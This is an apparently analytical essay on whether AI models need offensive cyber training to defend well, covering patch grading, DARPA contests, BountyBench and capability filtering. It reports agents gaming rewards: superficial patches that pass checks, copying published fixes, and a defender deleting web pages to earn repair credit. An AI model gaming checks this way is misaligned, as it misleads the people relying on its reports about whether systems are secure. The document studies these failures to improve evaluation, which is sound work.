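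The risk that GPT-6 Cyber adds over the standard Astra depends on how a criminal gets access. Someone who obtained an account under false pretences would gain a lot from GPT-6 Cyber, because it carries out requests that Astra refuses. Someone who could steal either model's parameters would gain less by choosing GPT-6 Cyber, because they could retrain Astra to refuse less and would then lack only the specialised model's extra skill.

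This weakens the case for asking developers to give up offensive training. If a company stopped making cyber models but kept improving its general ones, its next model could still be better at attack than its last specialist, as Astra was on ExploitGym. The same finding also weakens Zhuo and colleagues' case for training offensive agents, which is stronger if that training adds a skill that defenders could not get from a general model. A moderate gain could still be worth having. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber fail more than half of the ExploitGym tasks, and a defender responsible for thousands of programs would benefit from being able to prove that six more of every hundred flaws are exploitable.

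Small models gain much more relative to where they start because they start with so little skill. A model that breaks simple ciphers is not dangerous, and the published gains on outside tasks leave small models far behind the frontier. Strong open-weight models are a greater concern because anyone with a copy can train them further in private. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its Pro model, and 4% of the tasks were security tasks. If these cost as much as the others, they came to about $100,000, which a state agency or a large criminal group could afford, though it is unknown how much they improved the model's skill.

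These comparisons could understate the effect of offensive training, because they use Astra as the model without it and Astra may have had some. General models can be trained on attacks. MiMo-V2.6 is a general model, and its developers rewarded it for triggering thousands of real vulnerabilities. OpenAI's description of Astra's training does not mention security tasks, so it is unclear whether there were any. If there were, some of the improvement from Sol to Astra would come from offensive training, and the six to eight points would measure only the effect of additional offensive training.

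## How models are trained and graded as defenders

All the training described so far takes advantage of how easy attacks are to check. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, call success in attack "self-certifying", but success in defence is not. When the library's tester runs her exploit against the patched page and it fails, she learns only that this exploit no longer works. A slightly different request might still show another reader's loans, or the same check might be missing from a page she never opened. She also has to make sure the page still works for ordinary readers.

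Defence is harder still when a program has several flaws. Suppose the programmer forgot the check on five pages, and an agent has an even chance of repairing each one. If the chances are independent, the agent repairs all five only about 3% of the time, while an attacker with an even chance of exploiting each page gets in through at least one about 97% of the time. If training rewarded only complete repairs, about 78% of groups of eight runs would contain no success for GRPO to learn from.

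### Checking a patch

The usual check for a patch has two parts. A program runs the known exploit, which must now fail, and then the project's ordinary tests, which must still pass. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write this as

*R* = *S* × *F*

where *S* is 1 if the exploits fail and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 if the ordinary tests pass and 0 otherwise. Deleting the library's loans page would make *F* zero and leaving it alone would make *S* zero, so neither would earn anything.

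Models leave flaws exploitable and break working features often enough to justify testing for both. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 10.3% of model-written patches passed every functional test but left the software exploitable. For flaws in permissions, like the library's, the figure was 35%. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied flaws in software built around language models. It found that between 11% and 25% of failed patches, depending on the agent, stopped the attack by breaking something ordinary users needed.

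A bad patch can also pass both parts. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) shows this with a real bug in the programming language PHP. A function that produces a list of values crashed when it received certain mixtures of input types. The developers fixed the faulty check that sorted the inputs by type. A cruder patch makes the function reject any such mixture. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests, but PHP is supposed to accept some mixtures, such as a number and a piece of text containing a number. The cruder patch fails only on a new test that the developers wrote alongside their fix.

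Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs that came with developers' tests. Newer models were better at stopping the crash but only marginally better at passing the developers' tests. A patch can also pass by switching off the affected feature or blocking the one input that the checker uses. Some agents copied the published fix from the internet, as MiMo-V2.6 did in training.

Automatic checks can pass many wrong patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran two patching agents on flaws from a DARPA contest and had specialists read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The specialists judged 20 of one agent's 53 passing patches wrong, and 26 of the other's 57. Some patches limited how many times a loop could repeat instead of fixing the reason it never ended. Another stopped a crash in an image program but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The agents used models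 from early 2025, so the error rates may be lower now.

If a patch passes grading without fixing the vulnerability, the model is still rewarded during training, and Le and colleagues warn that each such reward teaches it to write similar superficial patches. If blocking one input is easier than finding the cause, training will reinforce that shortcut more often than a real repair.

CWE-bench shows how much work it takes to check patches well. It put new flaws into 250 real open-source projects, so that agents had no published fix to copy, and cut the agents off from the internet. The agents were told what the system was supposed to protect against, but not what the flaws were, where they were or how many there were. Panels of AI judges examined the patches, and people reviewed the cases where the judges disagreed with the automatic check. CWE-bench then added tests for incomplete repairs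 and removed tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with complete repairs in 67% of its attempts. It repaired 79% of the projects at least once in four attempts, but a defender could achieve that higher rate only by identifying which attempt worked. The test does this with hidden checks, which don't exist for a newly found flaw. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58% of attempts at about $0.04 each, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. That is cheap enough to run repairs routinely, if someone can check the results.

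Language models can help write the checks, but they make mistakes there too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a model to look for wrong patches that pass the tests of ordinary programming tasks, and the model found such patches for about 22% of the tasks. Other models wrote extra tests to close these gaps, but 62% of the new tests rejected the correct patch.

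The shortage of good checks limits how much a model can practice patching. Xiaomi chose crash-triggering tasks for MiMo-V2.6 partly because no other security task offered nearly as many confirmed cases. By comparison, *AuraForge* (2026) turned real security fixes into 679 training tasks with attack-based tests. Training on these tasks made models' code more secure and more likely to work. The paper leaves using the tests as rewards for reinforcement learning to future work.

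When no test can run, some projects reward a patch for resembling a reference fix, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026). A patch can easily earn this reward without fixing anything. For example, a patch for the loans page could match the reference almost word for word but compare the wrong two reader numbers.

### Matching a reference in threat analysis

Defenders also have to interpret a constant flow of reports. An analyst who reads about a new flaw records its type, its severity and the relevant attack techniques, using standard labels that other security tools can process. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trained small open-weight models on 16 tasks of this kind. A program scores each answer by comparing it with a reference. A single label has to match exactly, a list of labels earns credit for overlap, and an answer that names the right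 general technique but the wrong variant earns partial credit.

Many questions have hundreds of possible labels, so a model may fail to find the right one in eight tries. In that case, Minerva shows the model the answer and asks it to explain why the answer is correct. A filter discards poor explanations, and the model then learns to produce the remaining ones without seeing the answer.

Across four models and 12 tests, this method raised the average score by 15.8 percentage points over the untrained models and by 4.3 points over GRPO alone. For Qwen3-4B, it beat GRPO by only 0.4 points on average, and it was clearly worse than GRPO in 7 of the 48 combinations of model and test. Alam and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep partly by its score on 900 questions that are also in the final tests. That could inflate the gain over the untrained models, though it should matter less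 for the comparison with GRPO, which had the same advantage.

A model can earn this kind of reward without much analysis. The severity test, for example, takes the average error on a severity scale that runs to 10, divides it by 7.7, and subtracts the result from 1. A model that called every flaw moderately serious and was wrong by 1.5 points on average would score 81%. One model rose from 76.0% to 87.6% with Minerva, so its average error fell from about 1.8 points to about 1.0. This improvement is real but much smaller than a reader might expect from a score near 90%.

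Checking a model's labels against a reference also doesn't test its reasoning. A model that has seen the answer can write a plausible explanation, which is why Minerva needs the filter. If the public database that supplies the reference answer contains a mistake, the model earns a reward for repeating it.

### Scoring a network over time

Defending a running network has no single correct answer to grade against, so simulators usually add up points over time. In CybORG, a widely used simulator, the defending program picks from a list of actions such as removing an intruder's software, restoring a machine or setting up a decoy. It loses points while an intruder holds machines. Simulated office workers also use the network, and in the later contest scenario CC4, the defender loses points if it disrupts their work. Without such a penalty, a defender could score well by cutting everyone off from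 the network.

A defender's score depends heavily on how the simulated attacker behaves. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) found that in the earlier scenario, CC2, the attacker learns nothing from a failed attack and tends to repeat it on the same service. A defender could therefore score well by keeping the attacker busy with a decoy that would not occupy a person for long. The paper also recommends that the scenarios account for the cost of running real decoys.

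### DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's 2016 contest between programs, shows how hard it is to write such a score even when experts know the risks. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain that a "perfectly secure" program is easy to write, because a program that does nothing has no flaws to exploit. They therefore multiplied three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

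Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program failed its tests or became slow. Security was highest when attacks on the program failed, and evaluation rewarded a team for proving flaws with attacks of its own. The qualifying round and the final used the same formula, but measured security differently. In the qualifying round, the organisers ran their own attacks against every program. In the final, only the attacks of rival teams counted. Price and colleagues give the resulting scores for four simple strategies:

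| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final, against a rival that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend perfectly | 4 | 4 |
| Only defend | 2 | 2 |
| Only attack | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the final, a flawed program that no rival exploited got the same security score as a repaired one. A team that installed a patch also lost its whole score for that program for one round, to simulate downtime. Suppose, for example, that a program stays in play for ten rounds and the team launches no attacks. Leaving the program alone earns 20 points if no rival exploits it. Patching it in the first round earns 18. Waiting until a rival exploits it and patching in the next round earns 17 if the exploit comes in the first round. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of an exploit is above two in three, and rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 programs.

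*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor later simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have finished third. The winner, Mayhem, ranked first in availability but sixth of seven in both attack and defence, according to lecture slides from the ISSISP summer school.

Teams also found ways round the rules on availability. Because the contest programs were so small, almost any patch would have slowed them noticeably, so the organisers had padded them with useless data and calculations. Some teams removed the padding and used the time and memory they saved for general protections that hid the flaws without repairing them. Several teams put back doors into their patched programs in case a rival copied them. Price and colleagues had spent a lot of time before the contest looking for ways to abuse the score, and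 they recommend that other organisers do the same.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams no longer attacked each other. Their systems, most of which relied heavily on language models, worked separately on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that a patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw at most two, because a patch saves developers more work. Points for both fell by as much as half over time. Teams could also earn up to seven points for correctly linking a flaw, its proof and its patch, or lose as many for a wrong link.

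Under these rules, teams got no credit for doing nothing, and a patch had to withstand every proof that any team had submitted for the flaw, not just those from the team that wrote the patch. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers also checked the patches by hand after the contest. People can do that for one contest, but hardly for the many thousands of attempts in a training run.

To discourage guessing, the organisers reduced a team's points when many of its submissions were wrong. The penalty started small and grew with the share of wrong submissions. A team lost about 6% if half its submissions on a project were wrong, and 13% if three in five were. Only 32% of the patches from the security company Theori were accurate, and the penalties dropped it from second place to third.

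In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries a correction giving the number of planted flaws as 63. Earlier accounts, including a DARPA podcast, gave 70. The article also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but it is a share of all 63.

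The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18, with patches for 11 of them, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12.

These figures combine the results of seven systems, each of which achieved less on its own. The ranking is also a poor guide to skill, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin partly because its system ran for all six days while some rival systems broke down. Even so, about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong.

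### AI agents in attack-defence contests

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested how a defender copes with a live opponent, which neither change in the AI Cyber Challenge shows. The test consisted of 23 attack-defence matches, each 15 minutes long, on Hack The Box, a training platform. Each of the two teams in a match had one agent attacking the rival's machine and another protecting its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

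| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers when a patch alone counted as success. When they also had to keep the services available, their success rate fell by more than half, and they no longer did better than attackers. Defenders often made services unavailable by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

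The sample is too small to support Balassone and colleagues' interpretation of the last two rows as near-parity between attack and defence. They infer parity because neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but their margin of error for the comparison with available services runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. People also had to redirect some agents, and the model is now well over a year old. The drop from 54.3% to 23.9% is more informative because it comes from applying a stricter standard to the same matches.

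The platform's own score has the same weakness as the scoring in the 2016 final, because a team can get full marks for defence without detecting a flaw if the attacker fails to get in. This happened to both teams in four of the matches.

### Training attackers and defenders against each other

Balassone and colleagues used a model that had already been trained. If the attacker and defender instead learned from their matches, the attacker could supply new attacks whenever the defender learned to stop the old ones, which a fixed set of tests can't do. However, the defender might learn to counter only that attacker's habits.

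Using an attacker that doesn't learn takes less compute. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), one model writes a set of attacks for each programming task before training begins, because writing new ones at every step would take too much compute. The model in training then receives the security part of its reward unless one of these attacks is shown to work. Flawed code therefore gets the full security reward if the prepared attacks miss the flaw. The researchers grade the model on other tasks, using separate tests that never served as rewards, to check whether it has learned more than how to withstand the prepared attacks.

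A student project in Stanford's CS224R course on reinforcement learning trained an attacker and a defender together. One copy of a small open-weight model attacked a practice network of four machines while another copy protected it. The defender gained points for closing flaws and lost points when the attacker made progress or a required service went offline.

The attacker clearly improved with training, capturing a user-level flag in 21% of episodes, compared with 2% for the same model without training. The evidence that the defender improved is weaker. The share of its commands that ran properly rose from 51% to 76%, but a command that runs properly doesn't necessarily protect the system. Within an episode, the defender tended to repeat its most reliable fix, and it covered no more kinds of flaw than the untrained model.

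In one episode, the defender deleted flawed web pages one after another while the attacker got in with a stolen password. Deleting a page removes its flaw but leaves the web server running, so the defender could earn the reward for a repair and avoid the penalty for an offline service. On the library site, a defender could delete the loans page and get credit for fixing it.

The students trained each version only once and did not test the defender against attackers it had not met. CybORG's CC2 scenario doesn't provide that test either, because its attacker does not learn. It is therefore unclear whether joint training produces a better defender or only one that is used to a particular opponent. Finding out would require training a defender against some attackers, grading it against others, and checking that the pages it protects still exist.

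## Whether defensive skill can be had without offensive skill

The best way to check a patch is to attack the patched system, so someone on the defending side has to be able to write attacks, but it doesn't have to be the model that writes the patch. At the library, the tester wrote the exploit, and the programmer who repaired the page may never have attacked anything. The dispute over offensive training depends heavily on whether AI models can divide the work in the same way.

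### Three meanings of "needed"

People who say that defence needs offence may mean any of three things:

1. Defenders need to know how attacks work.
2. A model that does defensive work needs to be able to attack.
3. Developers have to train that ability deliberately.

Hardly anyone disputes that defenders need to know about attacks. The library's programmer would see no reason for the check unless she knew that some readers would ask for records that aren't theirs. She can know this without being able to break into a website. Even if a defending model must be able to attack, its developers may not have to train it on attacks, because the ability could come from learning to program well.

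Leaving out offensive training produces a safe defender only if a model can defend well without being able to attack, and if it doesn't learn to attack anyway. If it does learn to attack, leaving out that training would do little to keep the ability from criminals, which would weaken the case for restraint.

### Defensive jobs that need more or less attack skill

| Job | What it would involve at the library | Attack skill needed |
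|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a flaw is serious | Showing that the page really reveals another reader's loans | Much |
| Testing a new patch | Looking for requests that still get past the repaired page | Much |
| Finding suspicious code | Noticing that the page never checks whose record it shows | Some |
| Writing a patch | Adding the check | Little, once somebody has described the flaw |
| Updating software | Installing fixed versions of the programs the site uses | Little |
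| Limiting permissions | Letting the page read only the current reader's records | Little |
| Rewriting code in a safer language | Using a language that rules out many memory errors | Little |
| Proving code correct | Proving that no request can return another reader's loans | Little, but somebody has to choose what to prove |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it, and points out that an attacker needs to do both. A defender often only needs to find the flaw, since a programmer can add a missing check without proving that anyone could abuse it. But exploits help a defender with thousands of suspected flaws decide which to repair first. GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known problems in Firefox were more serious than people had thought, and a model that could only find flaws might have left them low on the list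 of repairs.

Testing a patch takes less skill if somebody else has already written the exploit, because a program can rerun it. The tester still needs skill to think of variations of the exploit that the patch might not block.

The jobs in the lower half of the table protect a system without anyone having to predict a particular attack. A proof about the loans page would cover every request, including ones no attacker has thought of. But it would cover only the property somebody wrote down, so a proof about loans would not protect readers' addresses. Rewriting the page in a safer language wouldn't help here, because the forgotten check is a mistake in logic and the new version would repeat it. Limited permissions would have made the mistake harmless. Defenders therefore still need to know about attacks to choose among these measures, even if the model that implements them can't attack.

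Most of the dull problems that Saxe wants defenders to fix, such as outdated software and exposed administration pages, belong in this lower half. A model with little attack skill could do a lot of useful work on them. It would be much less help to people who maintain a browser or an operating system, where the danger comes from flaws nobody has found yet.

### The same flaws, attacked and repaired

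A fair comparison of attack and defence has to use the same flaws for both. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. Each flaw was used in three tasks. In the Detect task, the agent received the code and had to find a flaw without hints. In the Exploit task, it received a report of the flaw and had to use it in an attack. In the Patch task, it received details of the flaw and had to repair it.

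One of the flaws, in a platform for AI developers called Lunary, was nearly the same as the library's. A user could delete another user's project because the code didn't check for authorisation. An agent fixed this by adding a check that the project belonged to the user's organisation.

The agents, which date from early 2025, had up to three attempts at each task:

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
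|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
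| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

These models are now far behind the best ones, but comparing the columns is still informative. With o4-mini, OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 36 of the 40 flaws and exploited only 13, so it repaired at least 23 flaws that it failed to exploit. Refusals may explain part of this gap, because that agent refused about 11% of the time, but they can't explain the similar pattern for Claude Code, which had no such refusals.

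That is good evidence that a model can write a patch without being able to write the exploit, at least when somebody else describes the flaw. The patch scores are probably too high, since each patch only had to block one prepared exploit and pass a set of ordinary checks.

BountyBench can't show whether a model could find flaws without being able to exploit them, because an agent got credit for detection only by submitting a working exploit. Usually, the exploit had to succeed on the flawed version and fail on a version with that flaw repaired. This makes a vague task easy to grade, but an agent that identified the exact line and explained the mistake without an exploit would have scored nothing.

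Knowledge of attacks helped the agents detect flaws. When they were told which type of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard list of weaknesses has fewer than 1,000 types, so an agent could work through it. A defender can give a model that list without training it to attack.

The table also shows how much the tools matter. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws inside Codex CLI, which has tools for reading and editing code, but only 35% inside the custom agent, which typed plain commands. Its exploit scores in the two setups differed by just 10 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched better with Claude Code's tools but exploited better without them. A developer can therefore make the same model relatively stronger at defence by choosing its tools.

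However, tools don't remove the overlap between the two skills in the underlying model. The five custom agents shared a design and differed mainly in the model, and the models that were better at exploiting tended to be better at patching. The correlation is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across all eight agents it falls to about 0.1, because the coding tools raised the patch scores so much. Five models are too few to settle the point, but the pattern fits the idea that both skills rely on a general ability to understand code.

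### Attack skill as a by-product

Developers can get attack skill without setting out to train it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. Anthropic believed the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting. Its training data presumably still contained a good deal about attacks, since public text includes exploits, advisories and solutions to contest puzzles.

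OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a company network. The Decoder reports that AISI took this as support for its view that offensive skill is a by-product of general progress. GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence for this than the first model unless OpenAI also avoided security training.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 provide a better test, because Anthropic avoided training either of them on cyber tasks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 compares them with the restricted Mythos 5:

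| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model triggered a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a full exploit for part of Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic turned off its blocking safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure the models' abilities without the restrictions customers face. In 250 attempts, Opus 4.8 produced 22 full Firefox exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. Avoiding offensive training did not prevent exploit skill from rising, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that developers have to train that skill deliberately. The gains of OpenAI's specialised models suggest that deliberate training may still increase it.

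The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at developing exploits is weak evidence that a model can have defensive skill without offensive skill, because the two models differ in more than their security training. If Mythos 5 learned to develop exploits the way Mythos Preview reportedly did, Opus 5's lack of cyber training would not explain the gap.

A simpler explanation is that exploiting a flaw is harder than triggering it, so a somewhat weaker model would catch up on triggering first. Opus 4.8 fits this explanation. CyberScoop reports that without safeguards it could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real projects from a general description, yet it rarely turned a Firefox flaw into a full exploit. One generation later, Opus 5 did so in more than half its attempts. The next Opus model then caught up with the Mythos models.

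AISI's results are also evidence against a clean separation between defensive and offensive skill. AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged them about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly protected companies. Opus 5 completed one network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a harder one with basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models. These networks have weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, which an attacker can often use without developing a difficult new exploit. A model that lags at exploiting browsers may therefore still be dangerous to an ordinary company.

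Even a temporary gap has some value. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. For a few months in 2026, the public could use a model that found flaws nearly as well as the restricted Mythos Preview but was worse at building attacks from them.

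The cyber tests in Anthropic's system card measure finding and exploiting flaws, not the quality of security patches, so they don't show whether avoiding cyber training made Opus 5 any worse at repair. A single example suggests that it could still repair well. Anthropic reported at the launch that Opus 5 was given a real bug in a package manager, a program that installs other software, and that it found the root cause and fixed a case the community's patch had missed. However, Anthropic doesn't describe the bug as a security flaw.

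### Trying to take the skill out

Since models develop attack skill without being deliberately trained for it, a developer who doesn't want it has to prevent it or remove it. Anthropic tried to reduce it in Opus 4.7, but the result is hard to judge. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as less advanced at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview was more capable in general, so some of that difference would have existed anyway. The announcement gives no scores for the same model with and without the reduction.

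Judging a method for reducing a model's offensive skill requires measuring how much it weakens both attack and defence. Suppose that it cut a model's success at exploiting flaws from 50% to 20%. Most defenders would accept the trade if the model's success at repairing flaws fell from 60% to 57%. If repair success fell to 35% instead, the developer would have weakened both skills and learned that they are hard to separate. Anthropic has not published this pair of measurements for Opus 4.7.

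Filtering the training data has produced stronger results in another field. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. It reports that the model still lacked the suppressed ability after up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it, on as much as 305 million tokens (short pieces of text). This is impressive for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain.

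It matters that the filter acts before the model learns, because removing an ability from a base model is extremely hard, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The paper also notes that the usual approach of discarding whole documents can lose good data, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

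This problem is acute in security writing. A single page of an advisory may describe a flaw, explain how attackers use it and give the fix, so a filter that discards the page also removes defensive knowledge. A finer filter could keep the fix, but the fix itself shows where the flaw was. Neither filtering study measured how filtering affects a model's skill at attacking or defending computers.

The biological result also may not carry over. A person planning a biological attack needs particular facts, which a filter can remove. Zhuo and colleagues object that a model that reasons well about software can work out attacks for itself, and that an agent with tools can look up what the filter removed. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 supports their objection, because it came with better general ability. A filter strict enough to prevent such a jump might have to remove much of what makes the model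 good at programming.

Unlearning, the attempt to remove an ability after training, faces the same difficulty. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites standard tests such as TOFU, which covers facts about invented authors, and RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge. A model can forget an invented author without losing anything else, so success on such tests is weak evidence that a model could forget how to exploit a missing permission check and still remember how to notice one.

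### Models built for defence

Developers can train a model for a narrow defensive job instead of removing skills from a general model. VulnLLM-R, one of the specialised systems that Zhuo and colleagues describe, detects vulnerabilities by reasoning about what a program is doing at each point. It outperformed both general reasoning models and older tools that scan code without running it. RepoAudit reads whole projects and checks its own findings to reduce false alarms. Minerva's small models label threat reports, a task even further removed from attacking systems.

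These systems show that developers can train detection directly, which counts against the view that every defensive model needs practice at breaking in. Only a test of their attack skill before and after the specialised training would show whether they stayed harmless as they improved.

Detection is also hard to measure well. In February 2026, the best scores Zhuo and colleagues could list on two detection tests were 77.8% and 12.9%. The tests contain different code and labels, and many labels in this field are wrong because whoever assigned them lacked the context to tell whether the code was vulnerable. An exploit would resolve many of those cases, so the quality of a detector's training data may depend on attack skill even if the detector has none.

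The term "defensive" is also loose. Zhuo and colleagues' examples of defensive agents include PBFuzz, which automatically writes inputs that prove a flaw exists. Such inputs would also be useful to an attacker. For Opus 5, Anthropic lets everyone look for flaws in source code, which software makers have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which outsiders more often use. This rule sorts requests by who probably makes them, since the skill involved is largely the same.

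### A public defender taught by a private attacker

In Zhuo and colleagues' plan, the attacking agent stays in its closed range and helps to train the defensive agents that the public gets. BountyBench suggests that such agents could at least repair flaws, since the agents it tested patched many that they couldn't exploit once they had a description. The weaker point is what the public agents would learn about attack along the way, which depends on what leaves the range:

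| Material from the range | What the public agent could learn about attack |
|---|---|
| Finished patches | Where flaws tend to occur and what was missing |
| Regression tests | Inputs that set off particular flaws |
| Complete records of successful attacks | How to carry out an attack from start to finish |

Releasing the records in the last row would defeat the purpose, since CTF-Dojo's models became better at attacking by imitating such records. Releasing only patches and tests would be safer. But Zhuo and colleagues also want defenders to learn from the paths that attacks took, and developers would have to turn those paths into general advice before giving it to a public model.

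Even a patch contains information that helps an attacker. In ExploitBench, the model receives a flawed version of V8 along with the patch and has to write an exploit, and Opus 5 produced many. A model that has studied thousands of patches learns what missing checks look like and can search for places where nobody has added one. This skill is useful to both defenders and attackers.

Zhuo and colleagues hope the public agents can avoid "inheriting the dangerous action space of an attacker". An agent's action space is the set of actions available to it. A developer can restrict these actions on its own computers by letting the agent read code and suggest changes but not contact other systems. The restriction would disappear if the developer released the model openly, because anyone could connect it to other tools. The harm it could do would then depend on how much attack skill it had learned.

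The public agent would also have trouble confirming what it finds. One solution would be to send suspected flaws and new patches back to the range, where the private attacker could test them. The library wouldn't need its own attacker, but it would have to wait its turn and give the range an accurate copy of its site, which a bank or a hospital might refuse to do.

The proposal looks workable for repairing described flaws in shared, open-source software. It looks less promising for private systems, because their owners need somebody to confirm flaws on the spot and would probably ask for a model that can attack. Zhuo and colleagues argue for the separation but have not tested it experimentally.

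### The missing experiment

Researchers could answer much of this question with an experiment on four copies of one model. One copy would get no security training, one would practise attack, one would practise defence, and one would practise both. The three trained copies would get the same total amount of training, so that the copy trained on both had no advantage from extra practice. Researchers would then test all four copies on defensive tasks the copies had never seen: finding flaws, judging how serious they are, repairing them and securing a badly configured network. They would also test each copy's attack skill, with safeguards off so that refusals didn't distort the scores.

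| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The attack-trained copy defends better than the untrained one | Practice at attack carries over to defence |
| The copy trained on both defends better than the defence-trained one | Defenders benefit from deliberate offensive training |
| The defence-trained copy defends just as well as the copy trained on both | A developer can leave out offensive training at little cost to defenders |
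| The defence-trained copy also gets much better at attack | Defensive training spreads attack skill too |

The last two results could occur together, though they would support different sides. A developer would then have no reason to train on attacks but would be wrong to treat its defensive model as harmless.

The answer might also differ between tasks. Attack practice could help with judging severity but not with configuring a network, so the researchers would have to report each kind of task separately. They would also need several training runs for each copy, because chance differences between single runs could easily be larger than the effect they were looking for.

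A frontier model has strong attack skills before any security training, so a copy trained to defend would still have them. Comparing that copy with one also trained to attack could show whether the extra offensive training is worthwhile. To learn whether a defender needs offensive skill at all, researchers would have to start with a weaker model, or find a way to remove the skill and then measure the effect on defence.

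Nobody appears to have published this experiment. BountyBench compared agents that were already trained. Xiaomi mixed security tasks into a much larger training programme but did not do a matching run without them. The Stanford students came closer by training an attacker and a defender from copies of the same model, but they did not give either copy the other's training and compare the two as defenders. OpenAI has published scores for general and specialised models, but none for an otherwise identical model trained only to defend.

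Academic groups could run small versions of the experiment. AuraForge supplies 679 defensive training tasks and CTF-Dojo 658 offensive ones, but they involve different software, so a difference between the copies could come from the software rather than the kind of practice. Tasks built like BountyBench's would avoid that problem because each flaw comes with both an exploit and a patch. But each BountyBench task took up to tens of hours to build, and its 40 flaws are far too few to split between training and testing.

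## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Even without that experiment, people can compare what attackers and defenders have done so far with models that have both skills. The comparison has to cover each side's whole job, because a model can greatly speed up one step without speeding up the others.

### The steps each side must complete

An attacker has to find one usable flaw, write an exploit for it, and reach a system that still has it. A defender has to find the flaw, judge whether it is real and serious, repair it, and get the repair installed. The library's programmer can install a repair in minutes because she runs the only copy of the site. If a thousand libraries used the same software, a thousand administrators would have to install her patch, and a thief could attack the sites that didn't have it yet.

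Defenders lose some flaws at each step between finding a flaw and getting its patch installed, and these losses multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that defenders find 80% of a program's flaws, recognise 90% of those as worth fixing, repair half of these in time and get 60% of the patches installed. Users are then safe from about 22% of the flaws (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6). A model that found every flaw would raise this to only 27%, while repairing 80% of the recognised flaws in time would raise it to 35%.

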